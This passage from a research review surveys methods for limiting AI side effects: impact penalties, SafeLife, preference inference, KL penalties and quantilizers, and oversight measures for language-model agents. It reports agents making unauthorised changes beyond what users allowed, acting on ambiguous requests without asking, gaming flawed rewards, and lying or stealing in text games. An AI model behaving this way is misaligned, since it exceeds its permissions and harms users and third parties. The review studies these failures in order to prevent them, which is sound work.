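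A strong robot might park a heavy crate in front of a door. The robot can move the crate back, so with no discounting (γ = 1) the relative reachability penalty is zero, but a person in the room who can't move the crate is trapped. The designer could instead measure what the person can still reach, which would require an accurate model of the person's abilities.

### From gridworlds to SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules determine whether each cell on a grid lives or dies. An agent moves around randomly generated levels that contain many things it can damage, and a small disturbance can keep spreading long after the agent has left. The first agents trained in SafeLife performed their tasks well but caused large side effects. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains that SafeLife measures the damage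 by letting each level run on after the agent finishes and averaging its state over time.

Exact relative reachability isn't practical in such a world because it requires comparing every pair of states. AUP also had to change, because learning the values of many random rewards would have taken far too much practice. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) therefore preserved the value of only one extra reward.

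SafeLife can also penalize agents for side effects at every step. *SARL* used these penalties to train a separate safety agent that could work across tasks. A household robot would have no simulator to measure its side effects.

In their review *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans called the early results promising for some kinds of side effect but found that important problems remained unsolved.

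### Inferring preferences from how people leave a room

Impact penalties discourage even the side effects that people want. Shah and colleagues suggested that a robot could learn which changes matter by observing the room where it starts work. People have already acted in the room, so its state is evidence of what they value.

Suppose a person has crossed a room five times, each time taking one of two equally short routes, one of which goes through a vase. Someone who cared about vases would always avoid it, while someone who didn't would choose at random and leave it intact with probability 1/32. Finding the vase intact is therefore evidence, by a factor of 32, that the person cares about vases.

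Shah and colleagues' algorithm applies this reasoning to every past that could have produced the present state. It looks for the weights θ in the person's reward that maximise

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | θ), summed over all pasts that end in s₀

Here s₀ is the state the robot finds when it arrives. The algorithm assumes the person was noisily rational. The robot then maximises a combination of the inferred reward and its task reward. The researchers compared this method with relative reachability and with a simpler penalty for changing any feature of the room.

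| Test | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vase in the person's way | Spares the vase | Spares the vase | Spares the vase |
| A toy train that moves by itself | Breaks the train | Spares the train | Spares the train |
| Apples to harvest, but no reward for it | Leaves the apples | Leaves the apples | Harvests the apples |
| A train that needs batteries, but no reward for running it | Lets the train stop | Lets the train stop | Keeps the train running |
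| A vase far from the person's route | Spares the vase | Spares the vase | Breaks the vase |

With the simpler penalty, the robot broke the train to keep it from leaving its original position. Relative reachability prevented this, but it counted putting a battery in the train as damage.

The last test matters most for a learner whose abilities differ from a person's. The person's shortest route went nowhere near the vase, so the vase would be intact whether or not they cared about it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 to 1, as it was for the bottles on the low shelf when the robot knew that the person couldn't reach the high one. The robot was heading for a different place, and it walked through the vase on the way. A drone or a very strong robot would have many more routes that no person had used, so it could learn less from the state of the room about what to avoid on them.

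The robot broke the vase only because it knew exactly where the person had started. If it had been unsure, it would also have considered pasts in which the person could have broken the vase but chose not to.

The method assumed that the robot had an accurate model of its environment and a hand-written list of the relevant features. Small errors in either could lead to large errors in the inferred preferences. A follow-up, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, used learned features to extend the approach beyond gridworlds.

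### Keeping the learner close to human behaviour

Instead of measuring damage, a designer can limit how far the learner departs from what a person would do. A common way is to subtract a KL penalty from the reward:

(expected reward) − β × D(learner‖human)

If h(a) is the probability that the person would take action a, and R(a) is the reward for it, the best policy under this penalty takes each action with a probability proportional to

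h(a) × exp(R(a)/β)

A larger β keeps the learner closer to the person and gives the reward less influence. But because the penalty is an average, it can stay small even when a rare harmful action becomes much more likely. If a person would take the action once in a million times and the learner takes it once in a hundred, the action has become 10,000 times as likely, but the divergence is only about 0.08.

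A quantilizer limits the probability of every action separately. Jessica Taylor devised it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. The system ranks the actions a person might take by how well they meet the target. It then chooses at random from the top fraction q, giving each action the same relative weight that the person would. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the person, so for any harm

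expected cost for the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost for the person

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely ways in which a person might carry the box, and only the fastest breaks the vase. The person then has a 0.001 probability of breaking it. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer chooses at random among the ten fastest ways, so the probability is 0.1, the most that the bound allows. With q at 0.1, it chooses among the 100 fastest, and the probability is 0.01. An ordinary maximiser would break the vase every time because it always chooses the fastest way.

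The designer doesn't have to know what the harm is, or even that there is a vase. Among strategies that keep to the same limit on harm, the quantilizer also scores best on the target. But Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that its advantage depends on what the target leaves out. Carey splits what the designer wants into a stated reward and an unstated one. The quantilizer has the best guarantee if the unstated reward can be very bad but never very good.

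If the unstated reward has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee. In the person's average, large benefits from some actions could offset equally serious harm from others, and a quantilizer might select the harmful actions without the beneficial ones.

The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. If a harm takes three unusual actions in a row, and a system quantilizes each action separately, the harm can become up to 1/q³ times as likely, which is 1,000 times when q is 0.1. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

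Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, so an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers trained on human play beat the reinforcement learners in all three tasks. Carey reports in the abstract that they outperformed the baselines, but they did substantially better than plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q at 0.01, and somewhat worse in a driving task and a pinball game. The experiments tested misleading rewards, not damage to surroundings, so the evidence that quantilizers limit side effects is mostly theoretical.

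### When the person never does what the robot should do

Methods that keep a learner close to human behaviour fail in Christiano's block-stacking example. The person never stacks slowly, so a KL penalty rules out slow stacking and a quantilizer never chooses it.

Relaxing the limit doesn't help. Carey proved that if a strategy sometimes takes an action that the person never takes, the person's record puts no bound on how bad that action could be. For example, slow stacking is harmless, but you can't tell that from recordings of fast stacking.

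The designer could compare the robot's outcomes with people's, instead of comparing their actions. Suppose that when people stack blocks, 94.9% of trials end with a standing stack and nothing broken, 5% end in a collapse, and 0.1% end with a standing stack and a broken glass. The robot may use any movements, but no outcome may be more than twice as common as it is for people. The robot could then stack slowly and succeed every time, but it could break a glass in at most 0.2% of trials.

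This limit covers only what the designer records. If the list of outcomes leaves out damage to the floor, the robot can scratch the floor in every trial. If the list includes how long the stack took, slow stacking has zero probability again. The limit would also forbid any outcome that people never produce, including a stack taller than they can build.

Another option is to use the behaviour of a team as the reference. If a person operates the robot by remote control, or works with an AI assistant, the recordings can include slow stacks. The bound then depends on how much damage the team does, rather than the unaided person. If the team breaks something in 1% of trials, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 could break something in up to 100% of them, so the bound gives no protection. The team would need to break things much less often, and the designer would need thousands of trials to confirm that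 it does.

### Unrequested changes by language-model agents

A language-model agent with access to someone's email or files can cause side effects without any unusual physical abilities. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often this happens in office work, using SABench, a benchmark of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task specifies which changes the user has authorised, and a program checks every change the agent makes against them.

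For example, a user asks an agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage. The agent sends the reply, but also comments on an internal ticket about the outage. In another task, the user wants to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but two emails have that subject. The agent should ask which one the user means before sending anything.

Across 2,211 runs with 11 models, 15.2% included an unauthorised change, and about half of those affected someone outside the organisation. On ambiguous tasks, models made unauthorised changes in 38.8% of runs, even though the instructions told them to ask when a request was unclear. Unauthorised changes were about twice as common when the relevant item belonged to a series or thread, or had related items in another tool, as in simpler situations.

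According to the paper, 12.8% of successful runs also included an unauthorised change. That figure overstates the problem because ambiguous tasks have no goal to meet and so always count as successful. On the other 156 tasks, the figure was 4.1%.

Success rates were a poor guide to which models were careful. DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 87.6% of runs and made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs, while GPT-5.4 met the goal in 88.1% and made unauthorised changes in 7.5%. All 11 models are older than the current leading ones. The benchmark counts unauthorised changes whether or not they do harm, and some people might welcome a change such as an extra comment on a ticket. Three annotators checked a sample of changes, and most of them reached a clear verdict on 78. The program agreed with that verdict on 72 of the 78.

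Agents can make such mistakes even when they know the risks. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and Li, 2025) found that models recognised dangerous commands more than 98% of the time when asked directly, but when acting as agents they passed fewer than 26% of tests of whether they avoided risky actions. A separate checker that first described the agent's situation in more general terms reduced risky actions by 55.3%.

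Developers can also restrict an agent's actions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes guards that give each tool call only the permissions it needs, and another that blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse. A common standard lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the labels are only advisory. In SABench, a policy of confirming actions cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but lowered their success rates by 13 to 17 percentage points.

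Training can include rules about how an agent carries out a task. *RLVP* (2026) rewards the outcome and penalises steps that break a rule, such as changing something before reading it. On one benchmark, this cut harmful actions about sixfold compared with rewarding outcomes alone. The 4-billion-parameter model tested there rarely completed the tasks with either kind of training, so the result doesn't show how the penalty would affect a capable agent's success rate. On simpler tasks, models broke almost no rules and still usually succeeded. Unlike an impact penalty, which is supposed to cover damage that nobody listed, this method needs someone to write each rule.

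At least one team has tested a form of impact penalty on language-model agents. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP by replacing the values of extra rewards with scores from other models. The agent proposes several actions, a, and rates the usefulness of each, U(a). Each overseer model i gives an action a score qᵢ(a), and the system chooses the action with the highest value of

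U(a) − λ × Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

where a₀ is a cautious baseline action. The system also adjusts λ as it goes along:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss measures the harm from the last action, α is the rate of harm that the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With both α and η at 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.01, so λ stays level on average when one action in ten is such a violation.

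Overman and Bayati used text adventure games in which a player can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored its options. Each result is an average of ten runs of one game.

| How the agent chose | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most cautious option | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Penalty with a 5% target | 6.2% | 39.5 |
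| Penalty with a 10% target | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Penalty with a 15% target | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by about 40% without lowering the reward. In a separate coding test, weaker models also kept a stronger agent's rate of harmful changes close to the chosen rate, but the agent solved fewer problems.

These results support penalizing differences between overseers' scores, which is a different method from preserving what an agent or a person can still do. The overseers in the games scored options for specific qualities such as honesty and fairness, so the designers had already decided what kinds of harm to look for. The games had no option to do nothing, so the baseline was the action a model had rated as involving the fewest violations.

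The system also has to find out about harm to adjust λ. In the games, it received a count of violations after every action. If an office agent emails the wrong customer, λ will rise only after somebody notices and reports the mistake. Overman and Bayati showed that the long-run rate of harm can still approach the target when reports are delayed, but they warn that the method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.
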